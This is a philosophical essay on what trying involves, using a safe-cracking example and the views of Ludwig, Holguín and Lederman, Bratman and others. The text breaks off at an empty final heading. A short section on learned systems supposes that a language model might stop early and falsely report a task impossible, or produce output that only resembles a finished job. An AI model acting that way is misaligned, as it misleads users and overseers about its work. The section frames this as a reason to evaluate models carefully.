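# Whether an agent that cannot guarantee success is trying to achieve a goal

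## What it means to lack a guarantee of success

Trying to do something means, roughly, acting towards doing it, whether or not one succeeds. Philosophers of action have argued at least since the 1950s about what else trying involves. Criminal courts also have to decide what counts as trying, because someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses has still committed a crime. The question now comes up about computer programs too, since a person who watches a program fail at a task may want to know whether it was pursuing that task at all.

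Suppose a safe opens with a four-digit code, and a person who has no idea what the code is has time to enter 100 of the 10,000 possibilities. If she doesn't repeat any, her chance of opening the safe is 1%. She knows she will almost certainly fail, but "trying to open the safe" is plainly the right description of what she is doing. In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) give guessing the combination of a safe and aiming for a hole-in-one as examples of things people often do while knowing how small their chances are.

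### Goals, means and strategies

The person at the safe is the agent, the one whose actions are in question (an agent could also be an animal, a company or a program). Her goal, or end, is the outcome that would count as success, here an open safe. Her means are what she does to bring that about.

A *sufficient means* is a course of action that brings about the goal in every circumstance the agent has not ruled out. An agent has a guarantee of success when it has a sufficient means and knows that it does. Suppose the code is 7291. Entering 7291 would open the safe, but it is not a sufficient means for her, because for all she knows the code is one of the other 9,999. Entering all 10,000 codes would be sufficient, but she does not have the time.

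A *strategy*, or policy, is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible course of events. One strategy is "start at 0000, count upwards, stop when the door opens or the time runs out". Another is "enter codes at random", which has a slightly lower chance of success, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.995%, because codes can repeat. Entering the same code a hundred times is also a strategy, with a chance of 0.01%.

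Ability is harder to judge. The person is able to press keys and enter 100 codes, but whether she is able to open the safe depends on how reliably someone must succeed to count as able. Even if her 43rd guess is right and she opens the safe, many people would hesitate to say that she was able to open it before she guessed.

Claims about what someone is trying to do also depend on how the goal is described. In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig gives the example of a man trying to intimidate somebody who is talking back to him and who is in fact a Harvard professor. It does not follow that the man is trying to intimidate a Harvard professor, since he may not know who the other person is. Likewise, if the safe contains a will that the person at the keypad doesn't know about, she is not trying to get at the will, even though succeeding would give her access to it.

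### Four ways of having no guarantee

The phrase "cannot guarantee success" can describe at least four different situations. In the original story, the person knows a method that works only sometimes. She also knows the odds, and thinking harder will not improve them. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is in much the same position.

Suppose the owner has left a riddle on the door whose answer gives the code. Entering that code is a sufficient means, but the person has not solved the riddle, so she does not know what to enter. She cannot calculate her chances of success, and pressing keys is mostly a waste of time because she first has to find the means. Mathematicians working on an open conjecture are in the same situation, except that there may be no proof to find.

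Things change again if a locksmith tells her that the keypad is dead and she believes him, because she now thinks that no code will open the safe. The change depends on her belief rather than on the keypad's actual state. If the keypad is dead and nobody has told her, she goes on guessing as before. Similarly, Ludwig says that someone can try to refute Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) even if the conjecture is true. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can still try once she is convinced that success is impossible.

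Finally, the safe might be in another building, with only the keypad in front of her and no sound or light to tell her what the door is doing. One of her codes may open the safe without her ever finding out. She lacks a *check*, an observation or signal by which to judge success. Lacking a check has little to do with the odds of success. If she has time to try all 10,000 codes, and the bolt stays back once a correct code has released it, she is guaranteed to succeed even though she never sees which code worked. A bad check can be worse than none, because if a green light on the keypad sometimes comes on while the bolt stays shut, she may walk away from a locked safe believing that she has opened it. An onlooker might then reasonably wonder whether she was trying to open the safe or to make the light turn green.

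### What people mean by "try"

Wanting the safe open is different from trying to open it. Someone can lie in bed wishing it would open and do nothing about it. A colleague watching someone else work on the safe may hope that she gets in. Hoping, unlike merely wishing, involves thinking that the thing might happen, but the colleague is not trying to open the safe either.

Intending is closer to trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three guises of intention: an intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. If the person decides in the evening to start on the safe at nine the next morning, she has an intention for the future but is not yet trying. At nine she enters codes with the intention of opening the safe, which is the second guise. Ludwig builds his account of trying on this guise. He proposes that to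 say someone tried to do a thing is just to say that they did something with the intention of doing that thing. On this account, the fact that someone tried implies neither that they succeeded nor that they failed.

The "something" can be very slight. Ludwig considers a man who has received, without knowing it, an injection of a drug that blocks the nerve signals to his muscles. The man decides to raise his arm and nothing moves, not even a muscle. It still seems right that he tried. Ludwig's answer is that he began to carry out his intention, and that this is a doing in a broad sense of the word, though not an action. (Holguín and Lederman deny that trying always requires an intention to succeed.)

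To explore how early trying begins, Holguín and Lederman imagine someone who promises a friend to try to climb Mount Everest, trains hard and buys plane tickets to Nepal, then has to cancel because of a pandemic. If a stranger asks "Have you ever tried to climb Everest?", a plain yes would be misleading. If the friend asks "Did you even try?", it seems true to answer "Of course, I bought tickets and everything". Holguín and Lederman leave open whether "try" has a different meaning in the two conversations or only different implications. They study the permissive reading, on which the tickets are enough and any amount of effort could in principle count. They are also drawn to a stronger hypothesis, that every other kind of trying includes one minimal kind.

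Ludwig places the start of trying later. He counts flying to Kathmandu as preparation for an attempt on the summit, and he does not count buying a can of paint as trying to paint the house. His test is whether the intention itself covers the step. An intention to paint the house covers moving paint from the can to the wall, but not moving the can to the house. This distinction is workable, but it may not matter much to someone who wants to know which goal an agent is pursuing. Buying tickets to Nepal is good evidence of a person's goal whether or not it counts as trying. The more useful default is therefore the permissive sense of "trying", which is acting towards an end with any amount of effort and at any odds. The word has that sense here unless otherwise noted.

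"Try" also has a more demanding everyday sense, *effortful trying*. People use it when they say that they can beat someone at tennis without even trying, or shout "Actually try!" at a team that is already running about. A person who enters one code and gives up has tried to open the safe in the permissive sense but not in the effortful one.

Many ordinary quarrels seem to depend on the difference between effortful and permissive trying. *Are you trying?*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a parent who should phone a child's teacher to apologize, calls once, gets no answer and gives up. "You didn't even try," complains the spouse. The parent could reply "true, but I wasn't motivated" or "yes I did, but not very hard", and the post leaves open whether anyone can determine which reply describes what really happened. Once the two senses are distinguished, there may be nothing to determine,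 because the first reply denies effortful trying, the second affirms permissive trying, and both can be true of the same phone call.

Courts need a stricter sense of trying than the permissive one, because they punish people for attempts. Planning a murder in one's head is not attempted murder. Yaffe's *Criminal Attempts* (2014) describes how judges have struggled to say where "mere preparation" ends. In one of his cases, Ronald Decker gave a supposed hitman a $5,000 down payment to kill his sister, but the hitman was an undercover police officer. The California court reasoned that the payment was one of the "slight acts" that suffice for an attempt. Yaffe objects that this phrase explains nothing, since nobody can say how slight an act may be.

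Yaffe's own account starts from a father who tells his child not to jump on the sofa, then stops her halfway through her run-up. She can truthfully say that he never told her not to *try* to jump on it. She still deserves to lose her ice cream, because forbidding an act already forbids trying to do it. On this view, a criminal attempt is the kind of trying that the ban on the completed crime implicitly covers. Yaffe identifies it as conduct guided by an intention that commits the agent to all the conditions of success. Duff (2012), in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, objects that an account along these lines is too wide and gives no plausible way of telling attempts from mere preparation. The Everest tickets raised the same problem, but in criminal law it can affect whether someone goes to prison.

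### Trying when success is certain

Now suppose the person knows the code. She enters 7291 and opens the door, never doubting that she would. Did she try to open it?

Ludwig quotes Wittgenstein's remark, "When I raise my arm I do not usually try to raise it." Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein hold that it is appropriate to speak of trying only when there is some doubt about success or some difficulty in the way. If they are right, lacking a guarantee of success is close to being part of what trying is.

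Most philosophers now reject this, and Holguín and Lederman trace the standard argument to lectures that Paul Grice gave in 1967. Grice separated what a sentence means from what a speaker suggests by choosing to say it. Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, explains the distinction with examples such as the word "or". A man who says "your keys are in the kitchen or the hall" suggests that he does not know which. If he knew they were in the kitchen, he was unhelpful but said nothing false. "She tried to open the safe" works in the same way. A speaker who knows that she opened it would normally say so, so saying only that she tried suggests that something went wrong. He can take the suggestion back without contradicting himself: "She tried to open it, and of course she managed, because she had the code."

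Brian O'Shaughnessy added an argument from onlookers, which Ludwig sets out. An onlooker in the doorway who wrongly believes that the lock is jammed can say, apparently without any mistake, "I don't know whether she'll get it open, but she'll at least try." She then enters the code and the door opens. The onlooker's presence made no difference to what she did, so if he was right that she tried, she would also have been trying if he had not been there.

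Ludwig is not quite convinced, because the fact that the onlooker's remark is reasonable does not show that it is true. He imagines lying in bed for an extra half hour on a Saturday while someone who takes him for a compulsive early riser reports that he is "trying" to stay in bed. Ludwig thinks it would sound very strange to say that this person *knows* Ludwig is trying. He ends by allowing both a stricter and a looser use of "trying", and thinks it makes no difference to the theory of action which one ordinary speakers follow.

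Holguín and Lederman also argue from ability. A person who knows that she can do something often also knows that she would succeed if she tried. Someone who has the code to the safe, for example, knows that she would open it if she tried. This knowledge would be peculiar if being certain of success made it impossible for her to try. This argument looks better than the one from onlookers because it does not rely on what people would find natural to say.

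Being certain of succeeding if one acts is different from being certain that the thing will happen anyway. McGinn argues in *Trying* that nobody can try to do what they believe to be inevitable. A man who feels his eyelid closing by reflex can at most try to let it close. Similarly, someone who knows that a timer will open the safe at nine whatever anyone does can wait for it to open, but on McGinn's view she cannot try to make it open then.

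### When the agent is a learned system

An observer watching a person at a safe's keypad can infer her goal from what people usually want from safes, and he can ask her. He has even better evidence with some programs, because he can read the goal in the code, where a programmer has written an instruction to enter the next number until the door opens.

A *learned system* has no such line to read. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well on some measure, and the programmers never write down a goal for the resulting system. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are learned systems. If a user tells one to open the safe, the instruction expresses the user's goal, which the system may or may not have adopted. The system might instead be producing whatever resembles a finished job, because such outputs scored well in training.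 So people have to attribute goals to it, which means claiming, based on evidence, that it is pursuing one goal rather than another.

Failure is poor evidence that an agent was not trying. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system with 100 guesses is trying to open a safe, and that it enters nothing if it is not trying. A system that enters 100 different codes fails to open the safe 99% of the time, and an idle one always fails. If the safe stays shut, the observer should lower his estimate only from 50% to 0.99/1.99, or about 49.7%.

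If the system has time to try all 10,000 codes, it no longer needs luck, but it can still fail. Suppose it enters the codes from 0000 to 2999 and then reports that the safe cannot be opened. It may have been unable to keep its place in so long a list, or it may have been able to continue but stopped anyway. The closed safe is consistent with either explanation, and so is the report, because the same training shaped what the system writes about its own efforts. An engineer would want to know which explanation is right, because a system that loses its place needs better abilities, while one that stops early needs different training. Researchers who test language models therefore try to measure what a system can do separately from what it does when given a goal.

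## What an agent must believe, want and intend in order to try

The person guessing the code to a safe thinks she might open it, wants it open and intends to open it. Most people who are trying to do something are like her in all three respects. If trying required all three, an observer who knew she was trying to open the safe could conclude that she wanted it open. If he learned that she thought it impossible to open, he could conclude that she was trying to do something else. Such inferences all seem to have exceptions, though philosophers disagree about how many are real.

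### How confident the agent must be

Holguín and Lederman set out three conditions that trying might place on an agent's beliefs. From the most demanding to the least, they are:

- She believes that she will succeed.
- She believes that she will probably succeed.
- Her beliefs leave open that she will succeed.

Lottery players and golfers aiming for a hole-in-one are enough to refute the first two, since they can know that they will almost certainly fail. (Donald Davidson's example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet, is also a problem for the first condition.)

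The third condition, here called the *possibility condition*, is consistent with these examples because the lottery player has not ruled out winning. Holguín and Lederman list Brian O'Shaughnessy, Hugh McCann and Fred Adams among its defenders. The condition fits how people usually behave, since someone who becomes convinced that a keypad is dead normally stops pressing the keys.

McGinn defends the slightly stronger view that the agent needs a positive belief that success is possible. He argues that nobody who believes it impossible to jump to the moon can try to do it. Such a person can only try to jump some of the distance, or act the part of someone who is trying to jump to the moon. McGinn also finds it hard to understand how a man who has no idea whether the jump is possible could try to make it.

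This seems too strong. A mathematician may have no idea whether Goldbach's conjecture is false, and if it is false, proving it is impossible. She can still spend years trying to prove it, as long as she isn't sure that there is no proof, which is all the possibility condition requires. McGinn's agnostic moon-jumper is probably hard to understand because it is hard to imagine an adult with no opinion about whether jumping to the moon is possible.

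### Trying what one believes to be impossible

Holguín and Lederman reject even the possibility condition. They think someone can be certain that a brick wall will not fall over, no matter how hard she pushes it, and still try to push it over, either for exercise or to prove that she isn't strong enough. As a real example, they mention Elon Musk's request that his assistant "try to break the window" of Tesla's supposedly bulletproof Cybertruck.

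Ludwig had used similar cases since *Impossible Doings* (1992), in which a man turns the key of a car whose battery he believes is dead, to pacify an angry neighbour whose way the car is blocking. *Trying the Impossible* (Ludwig 1995) describes a sedentary office worker who has never played softball. A friend insists that he could hit a ball over 50 metres if he tried. He is sure that he can't, and swings as hard as he can to prove it. The ball goes 55 metres, and when they repeat the trial he finds that he can do it consistently. The challenge was to show that he would fail even if he tried as hard as he could, so he could meet it only by trying.

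Ludwig's other main example comes from a short story, "The Ledge" by Lawrence Sargent Hall. The tide is rising over a rock off the coast of Maine, and a fisherman braces himself in a crevice with his son on his shoulders. Ludwig takes the father to know that they will both drown, and says it would be absurd to deny that he is trying to save the boy. This example is less convincing than the softball case. The father tells his son to kick off his boots and swim for the island if he falls, which is odd advice from someone certain the boy will die. He may well have a little hope left, and if so, he satisfies the possibility condition.

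The impossibility can also be mathematical. Nobody can trisect a 60° angle with only a straightedge and compass. That would require constructing a length equal to the cosine of 20°, which is a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. A straightedge and compass can produce only lengths obtainable from whole numbers by arithmetic and repeated square roots, and no solution of this equation can be obtained that way. According to Holguín and Lederman, a teacher who knows this can still try to trisect the angle in front of a class to show that it can't be done. She might also try in order to see how close she can get, or to gain intuition for a new proof of the impossibility.

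Some things seem impossible even to try, which is an obvious difficulty for Holguín and Lederman. A person asked to lift a rock while staying still could reasonably answer "I don't know how to do that", meaning that she doesn't know how to begin trying. The possibility condition explains this, because she knows that she would have to move to lift the rock. Holguín and Lederman prefer the explanation that she just hasn't thought of a way to try. If they ask her to lift the rock using only her mind, she will probably stare at it, scrunch up her face and imagine it rising, and they count this as trying to lift it. This is their weakest example, because a person who was only playing along would do the same.

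### Whether such people are only pretending

Defenders of the possibility condition usually reply that these people are not really trying. Holguín and Lederman attribute this reply to McCann, to Adams, and to Adams and Alfred Mele jointly. Perhaps the person at the wall is only pretending to try, or acting as if she were trying. Adams has a better version, which Ludwig discusses using the example of a boulder. Someone convinced that she can't lift the boulder may be lifting with all her might to show that she can't, without trying to lift it.

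Suppose, though, that the wall unexpectedly falls over. Holguín and Lederman say it would be strange for the person to explain, "I wasn't trying to push the wall over, I was merely acting as if I was trying!" It would be more natural for her to say that she was trying, but only because she was sure she couldn't do it. They then imagine her pushing the wall to show a wall-building company's shareholders that nobody can topple this model. If she only pretends to try, the demonstration is a fraud, because nobody should be impressed by a wall that stays up when someone pretends to push it over. They also point out that anyone who is trying as hard as she can to do something is trying to do it, and that telling someone to try as hard as she can is especially natural when everybody knows she will fail.

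These arguments work well against pretending but less well against Adams's version. Shareholders would learn a lot from someone who pushed the wall with all her might, whatever her aim. But a good demonstration takes more than strength. If she pushes at knee height, or keeps pushing steadily after she notices the wall rocking, a shareholder could complain that she did not test it properly. To satisfy him, she has to choose her height and footing, and adjust her pushes, in whatever way is most likely to bring the wall down. The goal of toppling the wall then explains nearly everything she does. Someone could still refuse to call it trying, but only on the grounds that she is not confident.

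Holguín and Lederman's last argument compares "try" with "decide". If everybody knows that a person is certain the wall won't fall, it sounds wrong to say that she has decided to push it over, but fine to say that she is going to act as if she had decided to. So speakers don't automatically hear "decide" as "act as if one has decided", and it would be ad hoc to suppose that they do this with "try". But there may be a reason for the difference. Trying, unlike deciding, usually has a visible part, and people might be readier to use a word loosely when they can see most of what it normally refers to. This argument therefore looks weaker than the one about the demonstration.

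### What connects an attempt to its goal

Adams also had a more theoretical reason for wanting the possibility condition. Something has to determine what an attempt is an attempt to do. If people can try to do what they think impossible, it seems that a philosopher could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing the abstract of a paper, or try to end world hunger by making himself a coffee. The possibility condition explains why these descriptions are absurd, since the philosopher knows that typing has no chance of getting him across the Atlantic.

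Ludwig answers that the possibility condition is not enough to solve this problem. Suppose the office worker just holds his bat out over the plate, thinking there is a tiny chance that the ball will bounce off it and fly 50 metres. He has not ruled out success, and he may even want and intend it, but he is still not trying to hit the ball 50 metres. On Ludwig's account, this is because he does not think of what he is doing as the kind of thing that brings about his goal. An agent who is trying must think of her action in this way, even if she believes that it won't work on this occasion.

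He compares this to the way people classify tools. A badly made wrench that cannot turn a bolt is still a wrench, because it is close to being one that works. If the same factory produces a steel ball by mistake, the ball is not even a defective wrench. Whether an action counts as trying depends on how different the world would have to be from how the agent believes it to be for the action to succeed. Turning the key in a car can count as trying to start it when she thinks the battery is too weak. If she thinks the car has no engine, it probably can't. Similarly, someone who accepts a challenge to try to end world hunger could meet it by sending $30 to UNICEF, knowing that this won't end hunger, but not by making coffee.

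Ludwig also proposes a *least resistance principle*, under which an agent who is trying to do something must, other things being equal, take what she believes to be the most effective means available. For example, someone who has to give a lecture in half an hour and sets out on foot when she could drive is not trying to get there on time. Holguín and Lederman object that an excellent tennis player can try to beat a weak opponent with her non-dominant hand, but Ludwig makes an exception for cases where success is virtually guaranteed. Holguín and Lederman also imagine someone who knows that a wall has one weak section but pushes on the strong section for exercise. They say she is trying to push the wall over, but this is doubtful, since she is carefully avoiding the one place where pushing would work.

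Holguín and Lederman note that the trisected angle is a harder case for Ludwig. The construction is mathematically impossible, so it makes no sense to ask how different the world would have to be for it to work. But the basic idea that the agent needs some grasp of the means doesn't depend on measuring differences between worlds. The teacher draws arcs and lines of the kind that do bisect angles and that do trisect a 90° angle, so she has a method that belongs to the task, unlike someone who made coffee instead. This would also explain why the example of the rock is so much weaker. Staring is not a method of lifting anything, so the person has very little idea of what she is supposed to be doing.

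The agent may also need a roughly correct view of the means. In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig imagines a man who yesterday saw somebody flap his arms in front of a door just as it happened to open. Today the man flaps his own arms in front of the door. If asked, he will sincerely say that he is trying to open it, but an onlooker may think that flapping has nothing to do with opening doors and so isn't an attempt. Ludwig connects this to a linguistic contrast that Yael Sharvit noticed. It sounds odd to say "Jack tried to start a car, but there was no car to start", but it is fine to say that Jack tried to find the Fountain of Youth and that there was no such fountain.

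Ludwig leaves the question open. For someone who only wants to know what the man at the door is after, the permissive answer, that he is trying to open it, seems better. He doesn't understand doors, but that is a fact about his abilities. The goal of opening the door explains why he is flapping his arms there and not somewhere else, and it predicts that he will stop when the door opens.

### Trying without wanting to succeed

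If a person can try to push over a wall she is certain will stay up, she doesn't have to want it to fall. Holguín and Lederman point out that if it fell, it might destroy a priceless work of art, or kill her. She is willing to push only because she is sure it won't fall.

They think that the same is possible even when the agent knows she might succeed. Suppose a woman is playing chess against an insecure friend who is 99% likely to win. He will be devastated if he loses, and equally devastated if he notices that she isn't trying her hardest, which he is good at spotting. She enjoys chess but doesn't care about winning. If she tries her hardest, there is a 1% chance of upsetting him. If she goes easy on him, she will almost certainly upset him, and even if he spotted only half of all sham attempts, the risk would be 50%. So her most sensible option is to try to beat him while hoping that she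 loses.

Mele had made a similar point. In Ludwig's version of his example, someone offers to pay a person a million euros if she tries to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not she succeeds. The money gives her an excellent reason to try but no reason to succeed.

In the ordinary sense, the chess player wants to lose, even though she looks for winning moves and plays them when she finds them. She could be said to want to win in a thin sense, if "wanting" only means choosing whatever makes an outcome more likely. But in that sense everyone who is trying her hardest trivially wants to succeed, and we learn nothing about what she would welcome. An onlooker could not tell from the game that she wants to lose, because a player desperate to win would make the same moves. He would have to find out how she would play if her friend stopped caring about her effort.

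### Whether trying requires an intention to succeed

Ludwig's own account makes intention essential, because it takes trying to be doing something with the intention of succeeding. He calls the account *deflationary*. On his view, "she tried to open the door" is a kind of abbreviation that leaves out what she did. The full sentence might be "she turned the knob with the intention of opening the door" or "she pushed with the intention of opening the door". He holds that no separate event called a trying takes place alongside the turning or the pushing. He finds some support for this in English grammar, because people can speak of "his openings of the door" but not of "his tryings to open the door".

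This account is attractive because it is simple and explains why talk of trying is useful. We can use it to tell a listener what goal someone has without saying whether she has reached it. But the account implies that nobody can try to do something without intending to do it. Many philosophers think that a person can't intend what she has ruled out, and many think that she can't intend what she in no sense wants. If they are right, the person at the wall and the chess player are trying without intending to succeed. Holguín and Lederman add that it seems clear that neither intends to succeed, whether or not these general claims are true.

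Ludwig accepts that people can try to do what they think is impossible, and replies that they can intend it too. The usual reason to intend to do something is that it makes one more likely to do it, but there can be other reasons. If someone wants to show that she can't lift a stone even if she tries, and trying requires intending, then she has a reason to intend to lift it. He says the runner likewise has a reason to intend to run the mile in under five minutes, because she will not get the million euros otherwise. He admits that it would sound odd for the person with the stone to announce "I intend to lift this", but he explains that the remark would misleadingly suggest that she thinks she has a chance.

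People may not be able to form intentions for reasons of this kind. Ludwig mentions Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make her ill for a day. He will pay in the morning, whether or not she later drinks the toxin. Many philosophers think she can't form the intention, because she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. Ludwig's runner is in a better position, because she has to act on her intention straight away and gets paid for doing so. Still, if the sceptics are right about the toxin, it is not obvious that a reward for intending can produce an intention.

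(McCann's position shows that the issues are separable. Holguín and Lederman list him as thinking that nobody can try what they have ruled out, but also as thinking that people can intend it. This is consistent as long as trying takes more than an intention.)

#### Experiments on impossible intentions

*Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2021) tested whether ordinary people think that someone can intend to do what she believes is impossible. In the first experiment, 540 adults in the United States each read one of five short stories, about a captured soldier facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowning swimmer, a heroin addict resisting his cravings, a physicist with an unsolved proof, or the man with the angry neighbour and the dead battery. In half of the versions the character believes that success is impossible and says "It's impossible but I will ...", while in the rest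 the character believes it is possible.

Participants then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that the character intended to do it received an average rating of 5.25 when the character believed success was impossible, compared with 6.32 when the character believed it was possible. For a character facing the impossible, participants gave an average of 1.98 to the statement that the situation was pleasant, so they were not just agreeing with everything.

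But participants might only have been repeating what the characters said about themselves. So the second experiment used only the story about the physicist, Sabrina, and made 290 people choose between two answers. Some chose between saying that she "does intend" and "does not intend" to solve the proof. Others chose between saying that she "actually does intend" to solve it and that she "is only telling herself she intends" to. A third experiment, with 140 people, repeated the second of these choices but added that Sabrina cancels all her other work and puts all her time and resources into this project. These are the proportions who said that she had the intention:

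| Experiment and choice | Sabrina believes it is impossible | Sabrina believes it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Second: does / does not intend | 94% (62 of 66) | 100% (77 of 77) |
| Second: actually does / is only telling herself | 46% (32 of 69) | 92% (72 of 78) |
| Third: actually does / is only telling herself, after she cancels her other work | 82% (49 of 60) | 96% (77 of 80) |

Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that the 46% was low because participants were charitable and didn't want to attribute such an irrational intention to Sabrina without good evidence, which the cancelled work provided.

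Another explanation is that the cancelled work made it harder to believe that Sabrina thought the proof was impossible. The group sizes give some support to this. The researchers excluded everyone who wrongly answered a question about what Sabrina believed. In the third experiment they recruited 159 people and excluded 19, leaving 60 who had read that she believed the proof was impossible and 80 in the other group. If the groups started out about equal, almost all of the excluded people came from the smaller group and didn't accept that she believed this. That is about 24% of the group, compared with about 13% in the second experiment by the same reasoning. Counting these people as not having attributed an impossible intention would reduce the 82% to 62%, which is still a majority but not a large one.

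The experiments also bear only indirectly on trying, because they were about intending and did not ask participants whether Sabrina was trying. They are relevant because some of the argument against Ludwig relies on the claim that a person can't intend what she has ruled out, and the results suggest that this claim is not part of the everyday meaning of "intend". Buckwalter and colleagues say they have not shown that intending what one has ruled out is rational or common. A philosopher can also use "intention" for a state of mind that plays a particular role, and a survey of how people talk will not settle what that role requires.

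### Two targets at once

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) holds that people form intentions largely so that they can plan. Someone who decides in the evening to work on a safe the next morning can arrange the rest of her day around it. Intentions can only support planning if they fit together, so Bratman holds that a rational person's intentions must be *strongly consistent*, meaning that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. Desires don't have to meet this requirement. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational if he intended to do both.

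He then describes a video game in which the player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and she doubts she will hit the target, but she is skilful, and if she hits it, she does so intentionally. Now suppose she is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. If she hits target 1 and misses target 2, she still hits target 1 intentionally. Finally, suppose the machines are connected so that both shut down if she is about to hit both targets at the same moment. She gets a reward for hitting either target, and she knows she can't hit both.

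It can be reasonable for her to aim at both anyway. Suppose she has a 10% chance of hitting with each missile, the two are independent, and they arrive together. If she aims at only one target, her chance of a reward is 10%. If she aims at both, her chance of hitting exactly one is (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 18%. There is a 1% chance that the machines shut down and an 81% chance that she misses both. Dividing her attention may make her less accurate, but aiming at both still gives her a better chance of a reward as long as her chance with each missile stays above about 5.3%.

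Aiming at both targets helps her only because the game is hard. If her chance of hitting with each missile is p, aiming at both gives her a 2p(1 − p) chance of winning, which is greater than p only when p is below 50%. A player who hit 90% of the time would cut her chance of winning from 90% to 18% by aiming at both, because the machines would usually shut down.

Bratman wanted to refute the *Simple View*, that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. Suppose the player hits target 1. She did so intentionally, so on the Simple View she intended to hit it. But she was trying just as hard, in the same way and with the same confidence, to hit target 2, so she must have intended to hit that too. She knows she can't hit both, so the two intentions are not strongly consistent, and having both would make her irrational. She isn't irrational, so she can't have had both. It would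 be arbitrary to say she had only one, because she was trying to hit both targets in the same way. Bratman concludes that she was trying to hit each target without intending to hit either one in particular. She did intend something, presumably to hit one of the two.

If this is right, Ludwig's account of trying is wrong. He can't answer as he did about the stone, because the player just wants the reward and has no special reason to intend the impossible. Instead, he says that she is only trying to hit one target or the other, and denies that she is both trying to hit target 1 and trying to hit target 2.

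His first reason is that guiding a missile towards a target is not the same as trying to hit it. If the rules were changed so that she won only by hitting both targets, she would move her hands in the same way, but she would be trying to hit the pair, and hitting target 1 alone would not be even a partial success. His second reason is that trying, like intending, aims at changing the world, so it must be subject to the same demand for consistency. If it is irrational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible, it is also irrational to try to do both.

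The changed game shows that an observer can't tell the player's goal from what her hands are doing, but it doesn't show that she isn't trying to hit target 1 in Bratman's game, where hitting target 1 alone would get her everything she wants. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that rational people don't try to do incompatible things, which seems to be false. A mathematician may spend her mornings trying to prove a conjecture and her afternoons trying to refute it. She knows she can't do both, and many people would think her approach sensible. Holguín and Lederman give the example of a darts player who has learned from experience that her best way of hitting the bullseye is to try not to hit it, and to aim about a foot above it.

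Ludwig could say that the mathematician is really trying to settle the conjecture, just as the player is really trying to hit one of the targets. She is certainly trying to settle it, but her goal of proving the conjecture explains why she tries to prove a particular lemma. Wanting to settle the conjecture would not alone explain that choice. Similarly, the goal of hitting target 1 explains why the player's left hand follows that target wherever it moves. Bratman's description of the case therefore seems more informative, and it is compatible with most of Ludwig's account of how the player's two efforts fit into a single plan.

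### Ordinary attempts

Holguín and Lederman think there is a real link between trying and these other attitudes. (They also keep belief, desire and intention out of the definition of trying because they want to show that trying to try is the same thing as trying.) They notice that in their counterexamples the agent has a reason to try that is not a reason to succeed. The person at the wall wants exercise, and she gets it whether or not the wall falls. The chess player wants to spare her friend's feelings, and beating him would not do that. So they suggest that something like the following principle may hold for what they call *paradigmatic trying*: if all of a rational agent's reasons for trying to do something are also reasons for doing it, then she tries to do it only if her beliefs leave success open and she wants and intends to succeed.

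The person at the safe fits this principle. She wants what is inside, which is a reason to open the safe, and she has no other reason for entering codes. Bratman's player is a problem for the principle, though. Her reason for trying to hit each target is the reward, which is also a reason for hitting it. So the principle implies that she intends to hit target 1 and also intends to hit target 2, although she knows she can't hit both. Either Bratman is wrong about the game, or the principle needs an exception for people who pursue several incompatible goals in the hope of reaching one of them. The parts about belief and desire are not affected, since she thinks she might hit either target and would be happy to.

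The exceptions may be common among people. Parents tell children to try to count to a million so that they will fall asleep, and someone who wants to draw a good circle may try to draw a perfect one. Holguín and Lederman suspect that this takes some sophistication, because the agent has to think about the effects of trying as well as those of succeeding. They suggest that trying may be a reliable sign of belief, desire and intention in much of the animal kingdom.

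To infer an agent's beliefs and desires from an attempt, an observer should therefore ask what the agent gains from the attempt itself. A dog that scratches at a closed door probably gains very little from scratching, so it probably wants the door open and has not ruled out getting through. A pupil's beliefs and desires are harder to infer if her teacher gives marks for attempting the hardest question in an exercise. She may be trying to solve it even though she believes she can't and doesn't care whether she does. The teacher could find out more by ending the marks for attempting it and seeing whether she still works on it.

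## Whether trying is doing one's best

A pupil who gets marks for attempting a hard question might write one line and stop. Her teacher may complain that she didn't really try. Some philosophers hold a similar view, that an agent is trying to do something only if she does what she thinks success requires, or uses the best means she has. If they are right, an observer who sees an agent knowingly use a poor method can conclude that the agent has some other goal.

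### Doing what success requires

Ludwig quotes a definition that Brian O'Shaughnessy gave in 1973. Roughly, an agent tries to do something when she intentionally does whatever she thinks she needs to do for it to happen, assuming everything else goes right, and does so for just that purpose. Someone who turns the handle and pushes to open a door, believing that this is all she needs to do, has tried to open it even if the lock is jammed.

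How much this demands of the person at the safe depends on how much she may leave to the world. She could claim that it is enough to enter 0000 and go home, since the world would be cooperating if that code happened to be right. She could also think that she needs to enter as many different codes as she has time for. O'Shaughnessy requires only that the world cooperate "suitably", which fits either view.

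Ludwig's least resistance principle is more definite, because it compares what the agent does with what else she could do. P(B|A) is how likely she thinks she is to bring about B if she does A. If she can do either A or A′, and believes that P(B|A) is much greater than P(B|A′), then, other things being equal, doing A′ is not trying to bring about B. So someone who enters 0000 a hundred times, knowing that she could enter a hundred different codes, is not trying to open the safe, however much effort it takes. The principle does not rule out entering codes at random, because that is only slightly worse than counting upwards.

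Ludwig calls this a sincerity condition because he thinks that trying involves being committed to an end, and that nobody is really committed to an end unless she is committed to the most effective means to it. He suspects that the lecturer who sets out on foot is trying to be late while keeping up appearances. When the agent thinks success is impossible, she gives every action zero probability of working, so Ludwig instead compares how much the world would have to change for each one to work.

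### Agents who avoid the best means

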